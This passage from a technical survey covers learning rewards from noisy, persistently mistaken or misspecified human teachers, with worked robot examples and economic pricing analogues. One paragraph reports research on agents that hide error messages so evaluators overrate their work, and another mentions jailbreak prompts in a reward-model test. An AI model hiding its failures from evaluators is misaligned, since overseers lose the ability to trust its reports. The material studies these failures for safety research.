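The scale of the rewards helps to explain why less reliable teachers were useful. Cleanliness and spiciness scores ran from 1 to 10 and the weights were large, so a typical reward gap between two restaurants was about 30. Even the teacher with β = 0.2 would make a mistake on such a pair only about once in 400 answers. A teacher with β = 1, which other papers often treat as the default, would make almost no mistakes here. A designer therefore can't tell from β how reliable a teacher is without knowing the size of the reward gaps.

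Fisher information quantifies this relationship once the learner roughly knows the reward gap g on a query. An answer's information about the weights is proportional to β²P(1 − P), which is largest when β is about 2.4/g. The most useful teacher therefore picks the better option about 92% of the time. This means β = 2.4 for a gap of 1 and β = 0.08 for a gap of 30.

Liu and colleagues build this into a D-optimal rule that chooses the query and the teacher together. They prove that the most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. They also prove that when every β is known, the error in the estimated weights becomes approximately normal as answers accumulate. The determinant of its limiting covariance matrix is no larger than it would be if the rule chose only the queries or only the teachers.

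Their main simulation had five weights, 20 teachers and 1,000 answers. The determinant was 5.6 (in units of 10⁻¹¹) when the learner chose both queries and teachers, 41 when it chose only queries, 2,571 when it chose only teachers and about 190,000 when it chose neither. Choosing queries lowered the determinant more than choosing teachers did. But the best method's average distance from the true weights was 1.25. The true weight vector has a length of only 1.12, so setting every weight to zero would have given a smaller error. This is hard to reconcile with such a small determinant.

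Freedman and colleagues add a cost for each question. At each step, their learner either acts, earning a reward it can't see, or pays a teacher to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead, so it can ask an expensive teacher only when the answer might change what it does. In one test, the learner recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more reward and estimated the relevance of papers more accurately when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random.

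The experiment shows the benefit of avoiding bad teachers more clearly than the benefit of learning from their mistakes. The simpler learners in the comparison were easy to beat because they consulted only the professor with β = 0.01. That professor identifies the better of two paper types only 51.7% of the time, even when their relevances are 8 and 1. After 1,000 answers about this pair, an estimate of the 7-point gap would still have a standard deviation of about 6.

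### Mistakes that the teacher repeats

Everything so far assumes that the teacher might answer differently if asked again. A persistent error is a mistake that the teacher repeats whenever the same query comes up. For example, a teacher who misremembers one cleaning method as quiet will make the same mistake each time the robot asks about it.

Suppose a teacher misreads each pair of options with probability 0.2 and gives the same answer every time the robot asks about that pair. The robot asks about one pair ten times and hears "first" every time. If the first option is better, the probability of this sequence is 0.8, because the teacher only had to read the pair correctly once. If the second is better, the probability is 0.2. With even prior odds, the ten answers therefore favor the first option by 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that it is worse. A learner that assumes independent mistakes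 multiplies the odds by 4 for each answer and arrives at 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1, so it treats the first option as almost certainly better.

After the first answer, the other nine have probability 1 whichever option is better, so their KL divergence is zero, as it is for a query that doesn't separate the candidates. If the mistakes were independent, the majority of nine answers would be wrong only 2% of the time. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes how repeating queries effectively turns a problem with independent mistakes into one without noise.

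Persistent errors break Freedman and colleagues' convergence proof for the same reason. The share of "first" answers to a pair tends to 0 or 1 instead of the probability P, so the formula gives an infinite reward gap.

Repeated mistakes can also make a good query rule harmful. The robot that could ask only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) chose (2, 1) whatever its belief, and this led it to the truth when answers were independent. Suppose instead that the teacher draws one answer from the logistic model for each pair and always repeats it. If A is true, the robot gets the answer "second" every time in 27% of runs and becomes certain of B, while if B is true, it becomes certain of A in half of all runs. A learner that models errors as persistent would assign zero information gain to a pair it has already asked about, and would move on to another.

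Moving on helps only while there are new pairs to ask about. Suppose the robot has only five pairs that two candidates rank in opposite orders, and the teacher misreads each pair independently with probability 0.2. The teacher misreads at least three of them 5.8% of the time, and the robot then favours the wrong candidate however long it continues. The probability of a misread majority falls to 2% with nine pairs and 0.04% with 25, but it stays above zero for any fixed number of pairs.

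The same limit applies to ranking a fixed list of items, since n items form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) measures a ranking's error as the total distance of the items from their correct places. It shows that no method that compares each pair at most once can improve on the sorting algorithm Quicksort by more than a constant factor. Its practical strategy is to sort the items repeatedly, which helps much less if the teacher makes the same mistakes every time.

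According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), the first active-learning algorithms with guarantees for persistent noise appeared in 2010. They are guaranteed to need at most as many queries as the best possible strategy, multiplied by a factor that grows with the square of a logarithm. The limit still applies, because even the best strategy has to work with the same pairs.

Asking about new pairs restores convergence if the supply of pairs is unlimited, the evidence they provide adds up to infinity, and the teacher's mistakes on different pairs are independent. Features make this easier because many pairs of cleaning methods can have the same feature difference. A robot that needs ten answers about the difference (2, 1) can ask about ten pairs that each differ by two units of time and one of noise. A learner that has no features and gives every item its own weight can't substitute one pair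 for another in this way.

However, mistakes on different pairs often share a cause. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, the average of any number of answers is less precise than the average of ten independent ones. At the extreme, one mistake affects every answer, and asking about new pairs can't correct it. Agnihotri and colleagues model a teacher of this kind.

### Error rates that change with the query

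Teachers also err more often on some queries than on others, and the logistic model accounts only for the variation that comes from the reward gap. Other differences in reliability do no harm if the learner knows them, because it can use the right β for each answer. If it ignores them, it may infer that two options have similar rewards when the teacher's answers are just unreliable.

Suppose a teacher with reward A knows more about time than noise, so that β is 2 on (1, 0) and 1 on (0, 1). The teacher's answers match those of a teacher with a constant β who cares half as much about noise as about time. Fatigue can have the same effect. If β falls from 2 to 1 during a session and the robot asks all its questions about time first, the robot will underestimate the weight on noise by the same amount.

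Liu and colleagues' model allows for expertise by giving each teacher a separate β for each topic. But if every topic involves only one feature, the data still determine only the products of β and the weights, so the learner can't tell whether a teacher lacks expertise in a topic or cares less about it.

Comparisons that trade one feature against another can solve this problem. With weights (1, −c) and queries (t, 1), as in the previous section, the teacher picks each option half the time when t = c, whatever the value of β. The robot can find c from the point where the preference reverses, even if it has misjudged the error rate. Near-ties are the best queries for locating this point.

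Teachers also err most on these queries. Kong and Yang assume bounded noise, which rules out error rates close to 50%. A weaker assumption, called Tsybakov noise, allows error rates to approach 50% but limits the share of queries on which they do. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that under this assumption a learner can learn to predict a teacher's choices from comparisons of random pairs, if the pairs come from a sufficiently regular distribution. Recovering the weights from random pairs is often impossible without strong assumptions, even when the teacher never errs, but a learner that chooses its queries can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

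Limiting the share of near-ties among random pairs doesn't protect a learner that seeks out near-ties. Suppose the teacher can't detect a reward gap smaller than 0.2 and guesses instead. If t is uniformly random over a range of width 4 centred on c, 10% of the queries fall in this zone. A learner that assumes a constant error rate of 10% and always sets t to the median of its belief will reach the zone after about six answers, and almost all its later queries will fall there. It treats each guess as 9-to-1 evidence, so it greatly overstates its precision, although its estimate should stay within about 0.2 of the truth.

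A teacher who guesses when two options feel the same favours neither. If the teacher instead always picks the first option in these cases, the preference reverses at t = c − 0.2. A learner that concentrates on near-ties will then settle on a value of c that is 0.2 too low, and asking about new pairs in the same order will lead to the same wrong value.

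## Teachers whose answers fit no candidate reward

The model is misspecified if no candidate reward gives the teacher's real answer probabilities. The learner still updates by Bayes' rule after every answer, and it usually still becomes certain of one candidate.

### The closest-fit reward

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the belief goes. Suppose the learner draws its queries from a fixed distribution in which query x has a share q(x). Each candidate w then has an average KL divergence from the teacher's real answers:

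K(w) = Σ q(x) · KL( real answer probabilities for x ‖ probabilities under w )

Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest K. If there is only one such candidate, it is the closest-fit reward.

Each answer adds K(w′) − K(w) on average to the log odds of w against w′. If w fits better, the log odds grow in proportion to the number of answers, and the probability of w′ goes to zero. If several candidates tie for the smallest K, the belief stays within that group but need not settle on one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version for models with infinitely many parameters. In their theorem, the speed of concentration depends on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near the closest fit.

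When the model is correct, the true reward has K = 0 no matter which queries the learner asks, so different query rules lead to the same reward as long as they keep separating the candidates. But every candidate in a misspecified model is wrong on some queries, so changing the query shares q(x) can change which candidate has the smallest K.

### How the choice of queries changes the answer

Suppose the kitchen robot compares options that differ only in time saved. The reward is w per unit of time saved, the robot assumes β = 1, and it considers only w = 0.5 and w = 1. It can ask about pairs that differ by one unit (x = 1) or two (x = 2). The teacher picks the faster option with probability 0.731 in both cases, perhaps because their mistakes come from inattention and don't depend on the size of the difference.

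| Query | Real P(faster) | P under w = 1 | P under w = 0.5 | Average change in log odds of w = 1 | Information gain at even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.622 | +0.026 | 0.007 |
| x = 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.731 | −0.083 | 0.018 |

Answers at x = 1 fit w = 1 perfectly, and answers at x = 2 fit w = 0.5 perfectly. Because an answer at x = 2 counts about three times as much as one at x = 1, w = 1 is the closest fit only if more than about 76% of queries have x = 1.

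Suppose four in five of the available pairs have x = 1. A robot that picks pairs at random ends up certain that w = 1, while one that maximises information gain ends up certain that w = 0.5. The second robot always picks pairs with x = 2 because, whatever its current belief, it expects them to give 2.5 to 3 times as much information as pairs with x = 1. It also becomes confident much sooner. After 100 answers, its expected log odds are 8.3 in favour of w = 0.5. After 1,000 random queries, the first robot's are only 4.6 in favour of w = 1, and there is still about a 30% chance that it favours w = 0.5.

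Even when every positive w is a candidate, random queries lead to w = 0.77 and information-seeking queries lead to w = 0.5. The difference matters if a robot has to decide whether one unit of time is worth a known penalty of 0.7. When the only candidates are 0.5 and 1, a robot that asks random queries and one that asks information-seeking queries make opposite decisions, even with the same teacher and unlimited data.

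The earlier remedy of mixing in random queries doesn't help much here. If the robot asks a random query with probability ε and otherwise maximises information gain, the share of x = 1 queries is 0.8ε. The robot would need ε above about 95% to become certain that w = 1.

Berk's theorem doesn't directly cover the active robot, because the robot's queries depend on earlier answers. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend it to a learner that uses its current belief to choose from a finite set of queries. They compute K using each query's share of the queries asked so far. After t answers, each candidate's weight is roughly proportional to its prior weight times exp(−tK), so the posterior concentrates on candidates whose K is close to the current minimum. This holds even if the shares never converge.

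The shares and the belief depend on each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium as behaviour that is optimal given a belief that best fits the results of that behaviour. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. In one of their examples, a monopolist wrongly assumes that demand is a straight line. The slope that fits best depends on the prices the monopolist charges, which in turn depend on the estimated slope. They note that beliefs can depend on the agent's actions in this way even if the agent never stops experimenting.

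### Several people treated as one teacher

When teachers differ in their rewards, and not only in their reliability, a learner that pools their answers has no single true reward to find. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context. Hidden context is anything, such as the identity of the person answering, that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model.

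A logistic learner with a separate reward for each option, trained on uniformly random pairs, provably ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a teacher prefers it to another option, and ranking by this count is equivalent to a well-known voting rule.

Suppose three people in a household of five prefer sweeping to mopping and mopping to vacuuming. The other two prefer mopping to vacuuming and vacuuming to sweeping. Each answer comes from a random member of the household:

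| Method | Against sweeping | Against mopping | Against vacuuming | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mopping | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| Vacuuming | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The learner ranks mopping first, although a majority prefers sweeping to either alternative. Mopping benefits from being preferred to vacuuming by a wide margin, so the ranking depends on how often the learner asks about that pair. If the learner divides the remaining queries evenly between the other two pairs, mopping comes first when more than one query in seven compares mopping with vacuuming, and sweeping comes first when the share is lower.

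Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, so their answers may not reflect their own rewards. If the three who favour sweeping claim to prefer vacuuming to mopping, the Borda count of mopping falls to 0.4 and sweeping wins.

A designer might prefer the learner to find each option's average value across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their comparisons whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and would rather see something else, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants is worth 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the answers favor something else, so the learner drops the information.

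Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. In general, no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone, because in their model each person's answer shows which option that person values more but not by how much. Different average values can therefore produce identical data. Least-squares regression on numerical ratings avoids this problem because it converges to the average value.

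They also tested hidden context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the combined data. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. The helpfulness model did so on 52.4% of prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%. The combined model wasn't given the criterion behind each comparison, so it learned a compromise that matched neither set of judgments.

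### Choices that go in circles

A single teacher can also give answers that no reward explains. Suppose someone prefers sweeping to mopping, mopping to vacuuming and vacuuming to sweeping, each with probability 0.731. With β = 1, each preference implies a reward gap of 1. The three gaps add up to 3, but under any reward function they must add up to zero because the comparisons start and end with sweeping.

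If the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, each method has a Borda count of 0.5, and the closest-fit reward gives them all the same value. The learner then predicts a 50% chance of either answer on every pair, although the teacher has a clear preference on all of them. The misfit is 0.111 nats per answer, equal to the average evidence that separated A from B on the query (2, 1).

If the learner never compares vacuuming with sweeping, it can fit its data perfectly with rewards of 2 for sweeping, 1 for mopping and 0 for vacuuming. It then predicts that the teacher will choose sweeping over vacuuming with probability 0.881, but the true probability is 0.269. Leaving out a different pair would put a different method first. A learner can therefore avoid the query that would contradict its ranking if it estimates that comparing its top and bottom options would be uninformative.

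Pooling several people's answers can produce circular preferences even when each person is consistent. If three people have the rankings sweeping–mopping–vacuuming, mopping–vacuuming–sweeping and vacuuming–sweeping–mopping, two-thirds of them prefer sweeping to mopping, two-thirds prefer mopping to vacuuming, and two-thirds prefer vacuuming to sweeping.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

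Suppose the robot can sweep crumbs into the bin or, more quickly, under the fridge. The teacher dislikes crumbs anywhere but sees only the open floor and doesn't suspect any are under the fridge, so the teacher prefers the quicker method. If the robot assumes that the teacher saw everything, a reward that ignores hidden crumbs fits these answers perfectly.

Unlike in the earlier examples, a candidate reward does fit the teacher's answers, but it is the wrong one. The robot becomes certain of it and predicts the teacher's answers accurately. If the robot instead modelled what the teacher could see, it would assign each answer the same probability under both rewards, and these comparisons would not change its belief.

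*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when a system then optimises the learned reward. In its examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log file. If the agent hides its error messages, the evaluator overestimates how well it did, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The evaluator can also underestimate the agent, because the log shows only errors by default and a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent may therefore choose a setting that fills the log with detail the evaluator would rather not read, which the paper calls overjustification.

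The learner may be the one with the restricted view. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that can't directly observe relevant facts, such as what a user intends. It estimates them from what it does observe, using a learned model of how the situation changes. They bound the error in the learned reward by the sum of three parts:

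- a sampling error, which vanishes as the number of comparisons grows;
- a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable;
- an error from the inaccurate model, which more comparisons don't remove.

The bound requires the influence of past situations to fade quickly enough that errors in the system's estimates don't keep accumulating. A coefficient α measures this and must be below 1. The accumulated error can be up to 1/(1 − α) times the error that a single step adds, or ten times at α = 0.9.

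### Teachers who are still learning

People may also answer before they know what they like. Suppose the teacher's true reward is A, but they give their first 50 answers to (2, 1) as if it were B because they haven't yet found out how little the noise bothers them. Those answers move the log odds by about 6.0 towards B on average. Once the teacher knows better, the robot needs about 54 more answers to bring the log odds back to where they started, and after that it converges to A. But if the robot moves on from noise to other features after the first 50 answers, its belief stays shifted towards B.

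*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a system that watches a person act while the person is still learning. The paper compares two assumptions about the person.

Under the weaker assumption, the person's average loss per step, relative to always taking the best action, tends to zero. The system can then learn which action is best but not, in general, the rewards of the other actions. For example, someone who always watches the same film satisfies the assumption whether they like it far more than any other or like all films equally. The system can still match the person's performance almost exactly by copying their previous choice.

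The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the logistic rule, using their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge to the true rewards. The system can then estimate each action's reward, up to an added constant, by taking the logarithm of the action's frequency so far and dividing by β. If the person's estimation errors over T steps add up to about √T, the system's errors add up to about √(T log T), so its average error tends to zero. This method still requires the person's choices to approach the logistic model, which may never happen if the person has a lasting bias.

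### Separating reward from bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn a teacher's biases along with the reward, which would be a natural response to all these sources of misfit. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour that the planner produces from the reward.

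Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. An earlier result on corrupted rewards then implies that, whatever the robot does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Observing the person in more environments helps with the ambiguities about shaping and next states, but not necessarily with this one.

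In other fields, a preference for simple explanations often gets round results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and its reward, and find three kinds of bad explanation that are short:

- The person has no preferences and simply behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and values each action they take for its own sake.
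- The person has the opposite of their true reward and systematically does the opposite of what it recommends.

The explanation with the opposite reward leaves the sign of the reward ambiguous, as contrary teachers do. It is only two minus signs longer than the true explanation, so a learner with a simplicity prior has almost no reason to prefer the true reward to its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is longer than the first two bad ones, because it has to include details such as exactly how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They state this as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments, and the argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

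The result rules out learning a reward from behaviour only when the learner assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and reward will let a learner infer the rest from data. After all, people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

Suppose that when comparing two options, the teacher picks the better one more than half the time on every query, and the learner assumes nothing else about the error rate. The learner can then learn as much from the majority answers as from an error-free teacher. For linear rewards and freely varying options, this includes the direction of the weights. The teacher who picks the better option with a constant probability of 0.731 meets this condition, although the logistic model doesn't fit them.

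Even this assumption can fail when people make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* describes a person in a grid who looks no more than four steps ahead, so they head for a small reward nearby and don't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes logistic choice infers that the distant reward isn't much better than the nearby one.

### Which wrong models leave the reward intact

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise exactly which mistakes in the learner's model of the demonstrator are harmless. They consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward under which its model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. A mistake is harmless if the learned reward is always equivalent to the true one, meaning that the two have the same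 optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

Under their central lemma, a mistake in the model is harmless exactly when, for every reward, a real person with that reward behaves as the model predicts for an equivalent reward. A wrong β meets this condition when the reward can have any scale, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The lemma also implies that the logistic model of demonstrations can be very inaccurate and still lead to the best policy. Suppose that in each state the person has some chance of taking every action, and their most likely actions are exactly the best ones. The model gives the highest value to the actions the person takes most often, so the learned reward has the right optimal policies, though it may rank the other policies wrongly.

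This framework requires that some reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. It therefore covers mistakes like the hidden crumbs, but not the teacher whose answers at x = 1 and x = 2 fit different weights. For that teacher, a learner can only find a reward that fits the answers as closely as possible.

Mistakes about the task do more damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the three standard models of demonstrators (perfect optimality, the logistic rule and a related model based on entropy) are not robust to a wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, because they leave ambiguities that are harmless only if the learner has the task right.

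Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem as the new mop in the earlier example. If the robot's model gives mopping a 50% chance of leaving the floor spotless, when the true chance is 90%, the robot can't rule out a reward under which mopping is worthwhile at 50% but a mistake at 90%.

A wrong discount factor can turn harmless shaping into a real change in the reward. Suppose the robot assumes γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.8, and the potential Φ is 100 at the sink and 0 elsewhere. Under the robot's assumption, adding 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not change the demonstrations. But harmless shaping at γ = 0.8 would add 0.8Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the robot's shaping adds an extra reward of 10 each time it enters the sink.

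### How far a small error can move the reward

Exact tolerance is a strict standard, since no model of a person will be exactly right. A designer might settle for a guarantee that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result against such a guarantee and one in favour of it. Both results concern demonstrations and measure the model's error by KL divergence.

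The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a demonstrator whose KL divergence from the assumed model is below that tolerance in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the dataset. Yet the squared error in the learned reward parameters is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the actions in the dataset. With continuous actions, a very narrow spike in probability can add almost nothing to the KL divergence but dominate the likelihood of the data. Hong and colleagues regard such a demonstrator as unlikely in practice.

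The positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some number c > 0. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour at the true reward

With unlimited data, this follows from the definition of the closest fit. The learned reward must fit at least as well as the true one, so the true reward's disadvantage is at most its own KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from the best fit has a disadvantage of at least cd²/2. Together, these two inequalities give the bound. This version assumes only that the learner's model is concave.

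In the time-saving example, suppose the teacher's real weight is 1 and the robot asks only the question x = 2, so it settles on a weight of 0.5. The KL divergence at the true weight is 0.083, and the curvature between 0.5 and 1 is at least 0.42. The bound on the squared error is therefore 0.39, and the actual squared error is 0.25.

Hong and colleagues tested several simulated biases in grid environments and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They also derived a bias from real people's demonstrations. In these tests, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. They also showed that the concavity assumption can fail even in ordinary tasks, using a simple navigation problem as an example.

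*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two papers start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique reward and that c is positive, but the ambiguities described earlier leave the likelihood completely flat in some directions. Where the likelihood is nearly flat, c is close to zero, and a small misfit can change the learned reward greatly.

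For linear rewards and comparisons, c depends on the queries. It is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the average Fisher information, so it is small when the learner has barely explored some direction. A kitchen robot that asks (1, 0) 99% of the time and (0, 1) the rest estimates the noise weight from very few answers, and a bias affecting only those answers can change the estimate substantially while adding little to the average misfit. Spreading the queries more evenly raises c but also changes how much each of the teacher's biases contributes to the average misfit.

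## Beliefs that never settle

A misspecified learner usually becomes certain of the closest-fit reward when the mix of queries is fixed, but it may never become certain of any reward when it chooses its own queries. Each time its belief moves towards one candidate, it may switch to queries whose answers count against that candidate.

### An information-seeking robot that cycles

An invented example shows how this happens. The kitchen robot can ask about two pairs of cleaning methods. The methods in pair a differ only in speed, and those in pair b only in noise. The robot considers two rewards. Under H1 the person cares about speed but not noise, and under H0 about noise but not speed. In fact the person cares about neither and answers at random.

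| | Pair a: P("faster") | Pair b: P("quieter") |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Real person | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each candidate is right about one pair and wrong about the other. A robot that maximises information gain asks about the pair on which its favoured candidate makes the firmer prediction. At a belief of 0.8 in H1, for example, the expected gain is 0.073 nats for pair a and 0.061 for pair b, so the robot asks about pair a, where H1 is wrong. The answer "faster" multiplies the odds on H1 by 1.8, and "slower" divides them by 5. The person gives both answers equally often, so an answer about pair a moves the log odds towards H0 by 0.51 nats on average. Once the robot favours H0, it asks about pair b, and the answers move it back towards H1 at the same rate.

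Here is one possible run, starting from an even belief, at which the two pairs tie and the robot happens to pick a:

| Round | Belief in H1 before | Pair | Answer | Belief in H1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | a | faster | 0.643 |
| 2 | 0.643 | a | faster | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.764 | a | slower | 0.393 |
| 4 | 0.393 | b | noisier | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.764 | a | faster | 0.854 |
| 6 | 0.854 | a | slower | 0.538 |
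| 7 | 0.538 | a | slower | 0.189 |
| 8 | 0.189 | b | quieter | 0.115 |

The swings never end, and they occasionally reach high confidence, since eight "faster" answers in a row raise an evenly split belief above 0.99. A robot that stops when one candidate reaches 0.95 will therefore eventually stop at a wrong reward, and which one is random.

If the model is correct, the robot's belief is a martingale and must converge. The robot expects its belief to converge here too, because if either candidate were the true reward function, the answers would favour that candidate on average. But the person's real answers don't match either candidate's predictions.

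Although the belief keeps moving, the share of queries about each pair tends to one half. If pair a kept getting more than half of the queries, evidence for H0 would accumulate and the robot would switch to pair b. At equal shares, the two candidates fit equally well. A robot that fixed pair a's share at 60% would become certain of H0.

Adding random queries doesn't necessarily stop the cycle. If the random queries split evenly between the pairs, the pull towards the middle weakens but remains as long as the robot chooses any queries itself. If four in five random queries are about pair a, the robot becomes certain of H0 once more than 62.5% of all its queries are random.

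### The seller who misjudges demand

Economists found this kind of cycle in models of pricing. In 1991, Nyarko described a seller whose belief about demand never converges. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) recounts the example. The seller believes that customers are equally price-sensitive at every price, but doesn't know how sensitive. In reality, they are more sensitive at high prices than at low ones. At a low price, the seller concludes that customers hardly react, and raises the price. At the high price, the seller finds that they react strongly, and lowers it again.

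Nyarko's seller has two prices and cares only about current profit. Fudenberg and colleagues add a third price and let the seller care about the future. The prices, on a simplified scale, are −1, 0 and 1, and the seller considers two states of demand possible. The average profits from price a are

π₁(a) = −a(a − 2) in state 1

π₀(a) = −a(a + 2) in state 0

−a² − 0.3 in reality

The seller observes profits continuously, with random noise of size σ.

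| Price | Average profit in state 1 | Average profit in state 0 | Real average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller who is nearly sure of state 1 charges 1. The real average profit at that price is −1.3, which is closer to the −3 expected under state 0 than to the 1 expected under state 1, so the profits are evidence against state 1. At a price of −1, the profits are evidence against state 0. In both cases the log odds drift towards the other state at a rate of 1.2/σ².

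The middle price gives no information, because both states predict the same profit. If it is ever the seller's best choice, the belief stops moving and the seller charges it forever. Whether this happens depends on the discount rate r, which is higher for a less patient seller. At an even belief, the outer prices have an expected profit of −1, compared with 0 for the middle price. But the seller also expects to find out which outer price is right and to earn close to 1 from then on. Solving the seller's optimisation problem gives the value, at an even belief, of never using the middle price:

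−1 + 2/√(1 + rσ²/2)

This is positive when r is below 6/σ². A seller this patient never charges the middle price, and neither prices nor beliefs converge. A less patient seller ends up at the middle price. Fudenberg and colleagues state that the belief then converges to 1/2, but their proof shows only that it stops changing as soon as the middle price becomes optimal. For a seller who ignores the future, the middle price is optimal at any belief between 1/4 and 3/4. A belief that starts at 0.6 therefore stays there, and one that starts at 0.9 stops at 3/4.

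With a correct model, patience keeps a learner from giving up too early. Here it does harm, because the patient seller loses 1.3 on average forever, while the impatient one eventually loses only 0.3. The patient seller keeps accepting losses to get information because it always expects to benefit from learning the state.

The patient seller's belief also spends little time near 1/2. The drift is weak compared with the noise, and the model's equations imply a long-run density for the log odds L proportional to exp(−0.15|L|) for any σ. The seller is therefore more than 99% sure of one state or the other about half the time. Someone who looked at the belief at a random moment could easily think it had converged.

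One objection is that the seller would notice the cycle and reconsider the model. Fudenberg and colleagues reply that any path of profits is possible under the seller's model, so a Bayesian never has to reject it. They add that the analysis can describe what happens before a less strictly Bayesian seller tests the model and abandons it.

The belief can cycle only if each state loses support when the price is the one that is best in that state. If one state is at least as close to reality as the other at every price, the belief converges at any discount rate. Without the middle price, the belief in this example cycles at any discount rate, as it does for Nyarko's seller.

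### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The earlier description of a Berk–Nash equilibrium was informal. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, state it as two conditions on a mix of actions and a belief:

- Optimality: every action in the mix has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- Consistency: every candidate to which the belief gives any probability has the smallest average KL divergence from the real outcomes, with the average taken over the mix of actions.

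In the two-price version of the seller's problem, charging each outer price half of the time satisfies both conditions with a belief of 1/2. At that belief the two prices have the same expected profit, and when the seller charges them equally often, the two states fit equally well. So an equilibrium exists, but the seller's belief doesn't converge to it.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that actions can converge only to a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. Several candidates may tie for the closest fit to the outcomes of an action. In an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium, the action must be a best response to at least one belief over the tied candidates, while in a uniform one it must be a best response to every such belief.

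A belief can keep moving between tied candidates even if the action never changes. Suppose a robot asks one query forever, the person answers "first" half of the time, and the two candidates predict 25% and 75%. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 3, with no drift in either direction. After 100 answers, the log odds have a standard deviation of 11, which corresponds to odds of about 60,000 to 1. The candidate that the belief favors will still change infinitely often. If the robot's action is best under only one of the two candidates, the robot will eventually abandon that action.

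This reasoning works only if the tied candidates predict different outcomes. At the seller's middle price they predict the same profit, so the seller's belief doesn't change, and an impatient seller can keep charging that price even though it wouldn't be optimal at every belief.

The theorem holds for any degree of patience, but it does not guarantee that actions converge. Even a patient agent's final action must be the best one for current payoffs, because the agent doesn't settle until it has nothing left to gain from experimenting. There is also a partial converse. If an equilibrium action is strictly best under every closest-fitting candidate, then for some range of initial beliefs the agent converges to that action with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

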